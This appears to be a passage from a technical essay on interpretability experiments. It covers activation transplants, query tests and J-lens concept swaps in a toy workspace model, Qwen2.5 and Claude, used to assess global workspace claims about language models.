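A transplanted message can act on the receiver in two ways. It can change the query, so that the receiver retrieves Bill's sentence instead of Jeff's, or it can enter the receiver's state directly. He and Wu tested the first possibility from both sides:

- Restoration keeps the transplanted message but resets the receiver's last query to its value in the original run. The original answer came back in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.
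- Installation keeps the original message but inserts the query that the transplant had produced. The model gave the same answer as after the full transplant, again in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

Restoration alone would not have shown that the changed query is sufficient. Suppose the output depended on the product b·q of the broadcast and the query, with both at 0 in the original run and both at 1 after the transplant. Resetting q to 0 would return the output to 0, which could suggest that the query alone caused the change. But setting q to 1 while b stays at 0 would also give 0, which shows that the output needs the new broadcast as well. AFGW passes both tests, so for this content the changed query is both necessary and sufficient.

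As expected, the share of the receiver's last retrieval that fell on Bill's sentence rose, from about 0.01 to between 0.52 and 0.63. He and Wu also tried a second donor, in which a third person, Cara, holds the football. Installing only the query from that transplant gave Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without it. The query therefore specifies a person, rather than being a disturbance that happens to push the model towards "hospital".

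These tests work only if the experimenter knows when the receiver reads the message. In AFGW, the words that the receiver retrieves last feed directly into the choice of output word, which could favour retrieval in the last round. He and Wu trained matching models without this connection. On two-step questions that combined facts in ways absent from training, a transplant changed 547 answers. Restoring only the last query undid 487 of these changes, while restoring the queries of rounds 1 to 3 undid 546. The receiver had started to use the message earlier, so a test at the original site, the last query, would have underestimated the role of retrieval.

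The content can also spread over several messages. He and Wu tried a workspace with memory slots, similar to Goyal and colleagues'. In two such models, transplanting only the source's round-2 message gave 235 and 213 hybrid answers out of 512, while transplanting its messages from rounds 0 to 2 gave 432 and 416. Testing a single write would make these models seem to use the workspace much less than they do.

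### One message, three receivers

So far, only one module has used each message, but global access requires several to use it. He and Wu therefore trained a separate version with one source and three receivers. The source reads who holds each object, and the receivers read people's locations, colours and access rights, respectively. If a transplanted message changes the holder of the football from Jeff to Bill, the receivers should give Bill's location, colour and access rights as stated in the original input.

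The network computes the workspace once, and each receiver then writes its answer without access to the others' answers, as in the separate branches of the travel assistant test.

He and Wu tested two trained models on 512 episodes each. After they replaced one message with the donor's, all three receivers gave their own hybrid answers in 84% of the 1,024 episodes. Without the replacement, they did so in 3%. The three receivers never all reproduced the donor's answers in the same episode.

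The 84% is evidence that the receivers learned to use the message, but not much evidence that they share it. The design already guarantees that all three receive the same message. The transplant changed 2,926 of the 3,072 separate answers, or 95%. Even if the three receivers changed independently at that rate, all three would change in about 86% of episodes.

That comparison is rough, because a changed answer may be wrong. A better starting point is how often each receiver gave its hybrid answer, which He and Wu report for episodes in which ignoring, relaying and recombining predict three different answers for that receiver. The expected joint rates below are calculated here from their counts.

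| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Location receiver, hybrid answers | 132 of 160 (82.5%) | 132 of 160 (82.5%) |
| Colour receiver, hybrid answers | 348 of 384 (90.6%) | 316 of 384 (82.3%) |
| Access receiver, hybrid answers | 260 of 288 (90.3%) | 256 of 288 (88.9%) |
| Joint rate expected from independent receivers at these rates | 67% | 60% |
| Highest joint rate that independent receivers could reach | 83% | 77% |
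| Observed joint rate | 448 of 512 (87.5%) | 412 of 512 (80.5%) |
| All three correct with no intervention | 458 of 512 (89.5%) | 416 of 512 (81.3%) |

The expected rates of 67% and 60% are probably too low. They come only from episodes with three distinct predictions, which for the location receiver are 160 of the 512, while the observed joint rate covers all 512. The next row gives upper bounds on the rates expected under independence, calculated as if each receiver gave its hybrid answer in every episode left out of its own count. Averaged over the two models, the upper bound is 80% and the observed rate is 84%.

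The receivers therefore succeed and fail together somewhat more often than independent ones would. The transplant need not be the cause, because the models also make mistakes without one. When He and Wu transplanted the source's messages from rounds 0 to 2, the three answers in every episode matched those the same model gives when the donor's holders are actually in the input, including its errors. This gave 458 and 416 joint successes, only 10 and 4 more than transplanting the single message. So most of the failures occur on worlds that the model gets wrong even without a transplant.

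Those errors could cluster for two reasons. The source might send a wrong name, which would mislead all three receivers at once, or some names might be hard for every receiver to match with its own sentences. Only the first would show that the shared message makes the errors cluster, and the joint counts can't distinguish the two. The 84% is therefore good evidence that the three receivers are reliable, but only weak evidence that the shared message links their errors.

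A weaker transplant, with the message at an intermediate weight in the broadcast, would make it easier to tell coordinated receivers from independent ones. He and Wu varied this weight in earlier copies of AFGW with a single receiver. The transplant had its full effect at a weight of 0.97, about half (46 to 60%) at 0.3, and almost none at 0.01. In such a test, comparing only trials with the same pair of people would control for difficult names.

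Restoration and installation also worked on individual receivers, with both tests passing for 2,894 of the 2,926 changed answers. Restoring one receiver's query did not change the outputs of the other two at all. This rules out a chain in which, for example, the colour depends on the location, although the wiring had already excluded one. Training contributed a message in a format that three different memories can use. The source sends one name, and each receiver finds its own fact about that person.

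### Models that relay or ignore their messages

The same architecture can also learn relay. He and Wu trained two models in which the source reads both kinds of sentence. One received normal training data. For the other, throughout training on two-step questions, they replaced the facts in the receiver's memory that hold the answer with random ones. The receiver then could not get the answer from its memory, so the source had to compute it.

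At test time both models had correct memories. Each answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly, and each failed when the workspace was off. With an ordinary donor, relay and recombination predict the same word, and both models switched to the donor's answer in every case. With a donor for which the predictions differ, the model whose memory had been randomised gave the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the other model gave the hybrid answer in all 512.

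A small change to the training data can push a model towards relay. He and Wu repeated the training with random facts in a quarter of the two-step examples and correct facts in the rest. Four models trained this way each gave the donor's answer in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. A pretrained language model's data contains many facts that are reliable in some contexts and useless in others, so an experimenter has little reason to assume that the model's components recombine.

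In the travel assistant, a patch that already contains "Beijing" would be a case of relay. Relay is somewhat less likely if several readouts change, because a message that relays answers to three receivers has to contain all three, while one that works by recombination needs only the country. But a vector of several thousand numbers could hold three short answers, so a change in all the readouts does not rule out relay.

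A model can also leave its workspace almost unused. Another workspace model, built by He and Wu, had four competing modules and a broadcast to all of them, but one module could read every sentence and the output layer had direct access to the workspace. The inputs were short stories in which people move around and pick things up. Two such models answered all 8,192 test questions correctly. Neither zeroing the broadcast to the modules nor replacing it in all four rounds with a donor's broadcast changed any of 2,048 answers, because the module that read every sentence had worked through both steps by itself.

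Someone assessing only the architecture would have found specialised modules, a limited workspace and a broadcast in this model. The model meets many of the conditions that Butlin, Shiller and colleagues list, but its modules do not use what they receive.

### When a second route makes ablation misleading

A transformer has many ways to move information, but AFGW has only one channel. To make AFGW more like a transformer, He and Wu added a direct connection between the two reading modules. While training on two-step questions, they switched the workspace off in half the examples, so the model had to use the new connection instead. The two models they trained this way answered 364 and 363 of 512 test questions.

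Transplanting one message through the workspace moved 76 and 134 answers to the hybrid answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random changes of the same size. Restoration and installation both worked in 305 of the 309 cases that the transplant changed. Zeroing the workspace eliminated only 22 and 6 correct answers, so a researcher who relied on that test and did not know about the second route would wrongly conclude that the workspace hardly matters.

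The two results are compatible because they measure different properties. Zeroing tests how well the models perform without the workspace, which they were trained to do. The transplant tests whether they use the workspace when it is available. Replacing the broadcast with one from an unrelated input was a harsher ablation than zeroing and reduced the number of correct answers by 96 and 84, because a wrong message still misled the models.

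The query tests show where the receiver uses content, but not which route the content took to get there. He and Wu also transplanted content through the new connection alone, and resetting the receiver's last query undid almost all of those changes too (265 of 266 in one model and all 154 in the other). Content from both routes passes through the same query before it affects the answer, so the experimenter has to patch each route separately to tell them apart.

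A pretrained transformer is likely to resemble the two-route model more than the basic one. The travel assistant may use its representation of France whenever it is present, even if ablating that representation barely lowers accuracy. A successful swap is stronger evidence that the model uses a representation than a failed ablation is that it doesn't.

### A trial on Qwen2.5

He and Wu also ran the transplant and query tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open transformer with about 1.5 billion parameters. The model first answers a question about who owns something by giving a name. The user then shows it a table of names and locker codes and asks for that person's code. The name in the model's answer is the message, and the later table lookup is the consumer.

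The researchers replaced the layer 4 activation at the name with one from a run in which someone else was the owner. The model then gave the hybrid answer, which is the new owner's code in the original table, in 71 of 128 cases, up from 12. It gave the donor run's own answer in only 11 cases, up from 5, so it was mostly looking up the new name in the original table.

A transformer has no single query vector like AFGW's, so He and Wu instead controlled the attention weights at the position where the model writes the code. They did this in layers 20 to 27, where the model attends to the table, having chosen these layers on separate data. Of the 72 answers the transplant had changed, restoring the original attention weights reversed 71, and installing the new weights alone reproduced 71. Both tests succeeded in 70 cases, compared with 2 for random weights that differed by the same amount. Restoring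 only the information available at the attended positions, while leaving the new weights in place, undid 18 changes. The transplant therefore acts mainly by changing which positions the model attends to.

The effect is much weaker than in AFGW. The intervention produced the hybrid answer in 55% of cases, while the unmodified model answered 100 of the 128 questions (78%) correctly. The effect is probably weaker partly because the model could often get the owner from elsewhere in the conversation. It answered 69 questions correctly even with the name's contribution to attention removed at every layer.

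The trial was also an easy case for a transformer because the message was a visible word that the model had already written, and the researchers knew which later step needed it. A country that the model only infers from the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower has no known location like this. The trial had only one receiver, so it extends the transplant and query tests, but not the three-receiver test, to a pretrained model.

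### What carries over to ordinary transformers

The idea of choosing a donor that predicts a third answer comes from work on pretrained models. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) gave models a short story followed by a question, such as which city the story takes place in. They replaced the residual stream at the last token with the one from a run on a different story and question. In Pythia-2.8b, a patch before layer 13 changed nothing, and one after layer 27 produced the donor's answer. A patch at layer 15 or 16 made the model answer the donor's question about the original story. They tested 18 models on up to 15 tasks and found this hybrid behaviour in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task. A combination counted if the probability of the hybrid answer was at least 70% of the probability the model normally gives a correct answer.

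Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result with Llama-3-70B-Instruct in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. The model reads a story in which two characters fill containers with drinks, then answers what one of them believes a container holds. In one example, the answer is coffee for the original story and tea for the donor story. Patching the last token's activation from the donor anywhere between layers 34 and 52 makes the model answer "beer", because the activation at that depth contains only a pointer to the first drink in the story, which is beer in the original. After layer 56, the same patch gives "tea", because the model has by then retrieved the drink itself.

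So both recombination and something that looks like relay occur in ordinary transformers, and the depth of a patch determines which one it reveals. The activation at a given token first encodes where to retrieve information from, and a few layers later it contains the retrieved information. AFGW's rounds make the boundary between these stages explicit, but in a transformer the experimenter has to find it for each model and task. This is harder with several consumers, because the right layer to patch for one may be too late for another.

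Transformers also retrieve in messier ways than AFGW does. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question like "Who loves pie?". A model might find Ann by her position in the list, by the associated word "pie", or by a direct pointer to "Ann". Using donors for which these methods would give different answers, they found that the models mix all three. In Gemma-2-2b with lists of twenty groups, position alone explained only about 20% of the answers for groups in the middle. A formula combining the three methods predicted the model's output probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone.

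A patch in such a model can change some of these signals but not others, or make them conflict, so some of the resulting answers will match none of the simple predictions. He and Wu's two-way test of the query still makes sense here, but near-perfect scores like 2,047 of 2,048 are unlikely.

The receivers are harder to identify. In AFGW, the type of question determines which module answers. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor found attention heads that retrieve the city only if it has a particular name, such as Cusco. The consumer that finds the city may therefore consist of different components in different stories. Restoring one head's attention would then test the consumer for some inputs and miss it for others.

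He and Wu know that AFGW's location, colour and access receivers get the same message because they built the connection. A pretrained model offers no such guarantee, so the experiment would have to test whether the receivers get the same message, using the joint switch rate over both weak and strong swaps. He and Wu suggest workspace-like representations in large models as the next target for their tests. One candidate is the J-space, the set of activations in Claude that Anthropic regards as its workspace, but the content and query tests apply to it only once someone has identified the computations that read from it.

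## Replacing the language of a passage changes reports but not the continuation

When Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China, every question was about the country, so every answer should have changed. The clearest partial effect in their study comes from another experiment, in which the tasks depend on the language of a passage in very different ways. Swapping the language changed the model's reports on almost every trial but did not change how it continued the passage.

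### Eight passages and four kinds of task

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a short passage of prose whose language is obvious from the words but never named. The researchers combined each of eight passages with four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depends on the language (flexible inference), continuing the passage, and judging whether the passage changes language partway through (anomaly detection).

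They made the swap with the J-lens, which gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, according to how activations there affect what the model says now or later. At the tokens of the question, they exchanged the strengths of two directions, such as those for "Spanish" and "French". For a Spanish passage, this had the following effects:

| Task | Without the swap | After the swap |
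|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | peseta | franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Across all eight passages, reports and flexible inferences followed the swap on essentially every trial, while continuation and anomaly detection hardly changed. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens readouts at similar rates in all four kinds of task, so an experimenter who only read the activations would have had no reason to expect the tasks to respond differently to the swap.

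The joint switch rate would be close to zero for all four kinds of task together and close to one for reports and inferences alone. But when reports and inferences each switch this often, even independent readouts would mostly switch together. Eight passages is also a small sample, since a swap that works 70% of the time would succeed on all eight about 6% of the time.

The two unchanged results are weaker evidence than they seem for different representations of the language. The swap covered only the question, so it left the activations at the Spanish words of the passage unchanged. The model can attend to those words directly while continuing the text, and may even use the same kind of representation of Spanish there. It could have used the passage in this way for the author and currency questions too, but evidently didn't. The experiment therefore shows only that the model gets the language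 from different places for different tasks.

The continuation is better evidence than anomaly detection that a task can escape the swap, partly because the swap may not change the right answer to the anomaly question. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model detected the inserted French sentence even though the swap had made the surrounding language match it. But their swap exchanges the strengths of French and Spanish, so if the model represents both languages at the question and compares them, it still finds two different languages, and the right answer is still "Yes". Asking which language the inserted sentence is in would be more informative.

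### Asking for a line's width, or just breaking the line

A companion experiment used a number, the line width of a text, instead of a language. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters a line contains. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude eleven such passages and asked it to continue the text, state the width, or give the first letter of the width written as a word.

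For one passage, the model answered "46" and "F" (for "forty"). The researchers then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties, this time at every token position. The model now answered "65", one below the exact answer of 66, and "S", but it broke the line in the same place. The letter is a less precise readout, since "seventy" also starts with S.

The J-lens showed no number tokens while the model continued the passage. Numbers appeared at twenty positions when the question asked for the width, and at more positions when it asked for the first letter, although the model never wrote a number in its answer. The same pattern held across the eleven passages.

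This makes the unchanged line break less surprising. If the directions for 46 and 66 both have strengths near zero, exchanging them changes almost nothing, so the exchange could not have affected any consumer. The experiment still shows that the model represents the width in some other form, because the model breaks the line correctly even though the J-lens shows no sign of the number. When a question calls for the number, the model also represents it in a form the J-lens can read.

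Grammar and style behave similarly. When asked for the next word of one passage, the model chose the adjective "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" did not appear in the J-lens. When asked which part of speech would come next, it answered correctly, and "adjective" or a related token appeared in the J-lens at three positions in the passage. The researchers found this difference for six properties, including tense, dialect and tone, and the model's next word fit the property every time.

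The most useful test would swap Spanish for French at every position, including the words the model writes as it continues, because it would show whether the continuation depends on that direction at all. Neither main experiment covers this case. In the language experiment, the J-lens content was present, but the researchers did not intervene on it in the passage. In the line-width experiment, they intervened everywhere, but the continuation had no such content to swap.

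### Are the unchanged tasks automatic?

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, regard the result as a success for the theory because the swap affected high-level behaviour and left routine behaviour alone, as the theory predicts. Predicting the next Spanish word is routine for a language model, so it should not need the workspace.

They compare this with visual illusions, which can change what people see and say without necessarily changing how they move. For example, a disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than it is, yet someone reaching for it may open their fingers to fit its real size. They also point to an earlier study of Claude, in which the model's account of how it had added two numbers bore little resemblance to the method it had used.

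Gurnee and colleagues compare the line-width result with blindsight, a condition in which people can guess an object's position better than chance while reporting that they see nothing there. The comparison is loose, because a person with blindsight cannot see the object by trying, while Claude gives the count as soon as someone asks.

Continuation fits this explanation well, but anomaly detection fits less well because the model has to answer an explicit question about the passage, which looks much more like a report than like routine text prediction. The theory could still account for this if the model detects the change automatically and only the result, "there is a change", enters the workspace. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

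Exempting automatic tasks keeps this result from counting against the theory, but it leaves open how those tasks work. Reaching for the disc must rely on some estimate of its size that the illusion did not distort. Similarly, a model that continues in Spanish after the swap must get the language from somewhere, either from a separate representation or from the Spanish words themselves.

### Does the model store the language more than once?

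Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an introduction to the method, proposes that the model has at least two components or routes for the same fact. One supports automatic language processing, and the other makes "Spanish" available for reports and flexible reasoning. In this account, the swap disrupts only the second.

The line-width experiment is the best evidence for this, since the model uses the count when the J-lens shows no number. Claude's translation machinery also supports it. Gurnee and colleagues examined three features, or learned components, that help the model write French words. One responds to the idea of water together with common French words such as "avec" and "dans", and helps the model write the start of "eau". Such a feature could detect the language from ordinary French words without needing its name. However, these are only three chosen examples, and the researchers inferred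 what they do from the model's weights.

Another experiment separates the name of a property from the property itself. The researchers gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They ran similar tests for tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 texts for each property. The instruction typically raised the J-lens reading for the imagined property by several standard deviations. The researchers also used a probe for the property itself, after removing the part of the probe that lies in the J-space, which consists of the activations that a few J-lens directions can form when added with non-negative weights. The instruction moved this probe by at most about one standard deviation, while real examples of the property moved it by three to six.

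The reverse also happened when a past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's output by six standard deviations while "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking. Claude therefore has information outside the J-space about the text, and this information does not simply follow the label inside the J-space. The result does not show which of the two representations Claude uses to continue the text.

A model may well use separate representations for reports and for continuing a passage. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic requested, argues that a concept should have one consistent direction if many circuits produce and use it, much as good software has a common interface. But if only one circuit produces the concept and only one other reads it, the two may not use the shared direction. Gurnee and colleagues also cite work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that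 a model represents a person's name or traits in one format while the text is discussing that person and in another after the text has moved on. The model could answer explicit questions only from the format for the current person.

Viswanath reports in an online comment that the part of a concept outside the J-space affects Llama-70B even when the model denies noticing an injected thought. This is consistent with separate routes, but a comment is weaker evidence than a full study.

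### Is "Spanish" only a format for naming?

The J-lens finds directions by their effect on the words a model outputs, so the swap may have changed only the model's tendency to output "French", and the content that other processes share may be represented elsewhere.

The simplest form of this explanation, that the direction only produces its own word, fails. The model answered "Victor Hugo" and "Bonjour", neither of which names the language, and it answered "S" without writing "sixty". The model might still produce the language's name internally and then use it to look up an author. But if several consumers use that internal name, it is already shared content, though it may not be the only shared content.

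A separate experiment tested what the direction for a concept does at different depths. It used sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the country described or a different one. Psychologists use a similar contrast because people can produce a primed word without being aware of it, whereas psychologists take deliberately avoiding the word as a sign of awareness.

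The researchers kept 63 items on which the model did both tasks well. It gave the implied concept with a probability of at least 0.85 when asked to name it, and at most 0.15 when asked to avoid it. They then removed the concept's J-lens direction at one of two depths:

| Depth of the ablation | When asked to name the concept | When asked to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Early (38 to 54% of the way through the model) | Almost no change | The probability of saying it rises about fivefold |
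| Late (75 to 92%) | The model says it less often | The model says it even less often than before |

At the late layers, the direction behaves like an intention to say the word, as the naming explanation would predict. At the early layers it does nearly the opposite, since the model needs it to avoid saying "France" but not to name France. Suppressing the direction for another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect, so general damage does not explain the failures. Failures were rare to begin with, so even after a fivefold rise the model may still have failed less than half the time.

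Naming may still work because later layers infer France again from the Louvre and the iron tower, or because it uses information outside the J-space. Either way, the experiment complicates the division between reports and automatic tasks. Naming followed the J-lens direction on almost every trial in the language experiment, but here it did not depend on that direction at the early layers. Dependence on the J-space can therefore vary with the depth of the intervention as well as with the task.

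### Swaps that would tell the explanations apart

A swap of the whole language representation would help. The experimenter could take many passages in Spanish and in French translation, compute the average difference between their activations, and add it to the passage at one layer. The average should contain the language and little about any particular text. A variant would remove the part of this difference that lies in the J-space. The possible mechanisms predict different results:

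| How the continuation gets its language | Swap of the whole representation | Swap without the J-space part |
|---|---|---|
| From the individual Spanish words | French report, Spanish continuation | Spanish continuation |
| From a separate copy of the language | French report, French continuation | Spanish report, French continuation |
| From a shared content that also supplies the J-space with the name | French report, French continuation | French report, French continuation |

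A Spanish report with a French continuation would be especially informative. The published swap changed the report but not the continuation, so the opposite result would show that each can change without the other. That would be hard to explain if both depended on the same content. If both became French even without the J-space part, the J-lens direction would be a label that the model derives from something more widely shared.

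The experimenter could also block the swap's effect on naming the language. After swapping Spanish for French at the early layers, they would hold the two language directions at their original values in the late layers, where these directions mainly affect the word the model is about to say. If the model again reported "Spanish" but still gave Victor Hugo as the author, naming the language and looking up the author would be separate uses of the language representation. If the author also reverted to García Márquez, the author lookup would depend on the late representation of the language's name.

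### Removing the J-space from fourteen tasks

Gurnee and colleagues also removed most of the J-space's active content and measured what the model could still do. At each position, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions from the activation across a range of layers. They kept any direction whose token was among the model's ten most likely next words, so that the ablation would not simply block the answer. The light, medium and heavy ablations covered different ranges of layers.

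Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step to nearly zero. On ordinary text, the model's next-word predictions changed much less at most positions. The researchers then compared fourteen tasks:

- Five were almost unaffected, even by heavy ablation: multiple-choice exam questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.
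- Seven fell well below the level of the smaller, intact Claude Haiku 4.5: decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), questions with an intermediate step, translation, and writing sonnets.
- The other two used the same mathematics problems, with and without written-out working, and the written working made the model more robust.

This broadly fits a division between automatic and flexible tasks, but the two groups also require different kinds of answer. In all five unaffected tasks, the model chooses an option, assigns a label or copies words from the prompt, while in the seven impaired tasks it must produce an answer that the prompt doesn't contain. The ablation may therefore interfere with finding words as well as with reasoning. Leaving the most likely next words out of the ablation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because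 a longer answer also depends on words that the model will write later. Asking the same general-knowledge questions with and without answer options would separate the effects of reasoning and answer format.

Factual recall is the hardest case to classify. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the J-space is not involved in recalling simple facts, but once "France" is in the J-space, the model can recall its capital, currency and continent. Performance on TriviaQA, which also tests factual recall, fell sharply, although some of its questions may need more than one step.

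Part of the conflict may come from comparing swaps with ablations. He and Wu's two-route network used a message when it was available but could often answer without it. Claude may likewise use the J-space to find France's capital and fall back on another route when that content is missing. Ablating J-lens directions also probably leaves part of each concept in place because, as *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* notes, they only approximate the model's own directions.

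### Deciding beforehand what counts as automatic

If the greeting had stayed "Hola" after the swap, a researcher could have called saying hello automatic because it is well practised. If the continuation had turned French, the same researcher could have called writing a flexible task. Both outcomes would have counted in favour of the theory, because defining automatic tasks by their independence from the J-space is circular.

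Gurnee and colleagues offer a criterion that does not depend on the outcome, so an experimenter could apply it before running a swap. They propose that the model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to an arbitrary process that the context specifies. They do not know how general this is, and they say they cannot yet predict whether a given computation will use the J-space.

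For example, the model could either continue the Spanish passage or write a new sentence about the sea "in the language of the passage". Both tasks normally produce Spanish text, but only the second treats the language as a value to look up and use. Under the criterion, replacing Spanish with French should make the new sentence French but leave the continuation in Spanish. If both stayed Spanish, the difference in the original experiment might be due more to writing sentences than to flexible use.

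The experimenter should classify each use of a content separately, because a single task can involve several uses. In one example from the ablation study, predicting the next word of an ordinary text depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but gave a more generic continuation. Continuing a text may therefore use its language automatically and a person's nationality flexibly.

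Another way to make the prediction in advance is to vary how much the model has practiced a task. An experimenter could invent a rule, such as answering "7" for Spanish passages and "3" for French ones, and at first give it to the model only in the prompt. They would then train the model on the rule until it no longer needed the instruction, testing the same swap at intervals. If practice makes a task automatic in the theory's sense, the swap should change the answer early in training and gradually lose its effect. If the effect stayed constant, that would be evidence against this explanation, even if the model had become perfect at the task.

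## Changing a hidden reasoning step while probes still read the old one

In the language experiment, every word of the passage gave the model evidence for Spanish. Models also use concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, and researchers can test whether a later reasoning step depends on such a concept by swapping it for another. These experiments suggest that a probe and the model's answer can depend on largely different parts of the same activation, which makes it harder to count a probe among the readouts that should switch.

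### The spider question

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". This is a two-hop question because a model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. The J-lens showed the word "spider" at intermediate layers, although it appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions at every token position, Claude's top prediction for the next word changed from "8" to "6".

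The hidden step can be in a different language from the answer. When a prompt in Chinese asks for the opposite of "small", Claude answers with the Chinese word for "big", while the J-lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to "long", still in Chinese.

The researchers also ran a wider test on 50 factual two-hop questions, replacing each original concept with a random one from the same category. The model's top answer became the correct one for the new concept in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so Haiku's lower rate could be due to chance.

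### Did the swap carry the answer with it?

The direction for "ant" might overlap with the direction for "6", because ants and the number six often occur together in text. If so, the swap would be a case of relay, turning 8 into 6 by inserting the answer without the model looking up how many legs an ant has.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the hidden step (spider for ant) or the answer (8 for 6) at different depths. If the step swap worked only because it contained some of the answer swap, both should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the step swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the model's layers. So in some layers the model already uses "spider" but replacing "8" does little, presumably because the model hasn't computed the answer yet. A median over successful trials doesn't rule out overlap in individual prompts,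 but overlap can't be the usual explanation.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers a subtler version in his part of the external commentary. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might represent a general "Frenchness" and, in parallel, work out that it needs a capital city. Adding the two could give "Paris" without the model first finding France and then looking up its capital. Nanda argues that swapping France and swapping Paris should then be about equally effective. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate step was clearly more effective than swapping the answer, so he thinks this explanation is unlikely.

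Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49 without writing out the intermediate results, 21 and 42. The J-lens ranked 21 first at one depth, 42 first about eight percent of the model's depth later, and 49 first only in the final layers. In patching experiments, these numbers affected the computation at the same depths. Nanda finds this persuasive partly because concept directions calculated from average differences in activations, without the J-lens, gave the same order.

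However, this is a chain, so if replacing 21 changed both 42 and 49, that would not be evidence of broadcast. The experimenter would still have to show that several consumers use the 21 directly, for example by asking in separate branches whether it is odd and whether it is greater than 20.

### Splitting the hidden step in two

The swaps above use J-lens directions, so they can't show whether other directions for the same concept would work as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a probe for each hidden concept from average activations on prompts that gave different clues to the concept and asked different questions about it.

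They split each probe vector p into two parts:

$$p = p_J + p_R$$

The first part, p_J, approximates the probe with 25 J-lens directions that have non-negative weights. The second, p_R, is the remainder. Typically, p_J accounted for only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, meaning its squared length. The researchers then repeated the swap on 90 two-hop questions, exchanging one part at a time.

The researchers ran a parallel experiment on verbal reports, in which Claude had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Replacing its internal representation of "soccer" with that of "rugby" at every position, including the one just before the answer, made it name rugby. For the split version, the researchers took each concept's vector from the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. This time they used 16 J-lens directions for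 the J-space part, which held a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance.

| What the researchers exchanged | Two-hop questions: new answer ranked first | Verbal report: new item in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions of the two concepts | 60% | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 6% | 0% |

Within each column, the small J-space part had much more effect than the large remainder. The columns use different measures, so 61% and 59% don't mean that the two kinds of task respond equally.

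In the comparison for verbal reports, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. The J-space part had 6.5% of the squared length, or about a quarter of the length, so rescaling enlarged it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The result shows that reports are much more sensitive to a change of a given size inside the J-space than outside it, but it is weaker evidence of how much each part contributes at its natural strength.

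When the researchers swap the remainder from China to France, later layers may recognise France from it and write "France" into the J-space. The remainder would then affect the answer only through the J-space. To block this route, the researchers clamped the concept's J-space coordinates to their values from the original run, at every position and layer in the report experiment. With clamping, the success rate on two-hop questions fell from 28% to 6%, or from about 25 questions to 5.

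Clamping keeps the old concept in the J-space while the remainder changes to the new one, so a consumer that needed both parts to agree would also fail to switch. He and Wu's restoration test has the same limitation, which is why they paired it with installation. The J-space swap is a partial counterpart to installation, since it changed 61% of answers without directly altering the remainder. But later layers could have updated the remainder in response, so the two results together don't prove that the answer never uses the remainder.

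### What a probe would read after the swap

Suppose the travel assistant's activation contains France, and the experimenter exchanges only the J-space parts of France and China. A probe for France that uses the whole activation then changes from p_F·h to

$$p_F \cdot h' = p_F \cdot h - p_F \cdot p_{F,J} + p_F \cdot p_{C,J}$$

A rough estimate assumes that the two concept vectors are perpendicular and equally long, that their J-space parts don't overlap with the other concept, and that the activation contains France at full strength. The probe's reading then starts at 1 for France and 0 for China. If the J-space part holds 10 to 15% of each vector's squared length, the swap lowers the France reading to 0.85–0.90 and raises the China reading to 0.10–0.15. The probe would still classify the country as France, although the same swap might make the model answer "Beijing".

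Enlarging the swap would not necessarily raise the China reading above the France reading. If the experimenter scaled the J-space parts up to the length of the full concept vectors, the France reading would fall to between 0.61 and 0.68 and the China reading would rise to between 0.32 and 0.39.

These figures are inferred from the reported variance shares, not measured with a probe after a swap. Real concept vectors overlap, and a probe trained to separate France from China might give more weight to the J-space part than an average difference does. Later layers also respond to the new content, and may write enough facts about China into the residual stream to change the probe's output. A direct test would apply the same probe at every layer above the swap, using only the trials where the answer changed.

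The instruction to imagine JavaScript as Python changed the J-lens reading but hardly changed the output of the probe outside the J-space, which gives the inference some support. But an instruction can act in many places at once, so this doesn't show what would happen after a swap.

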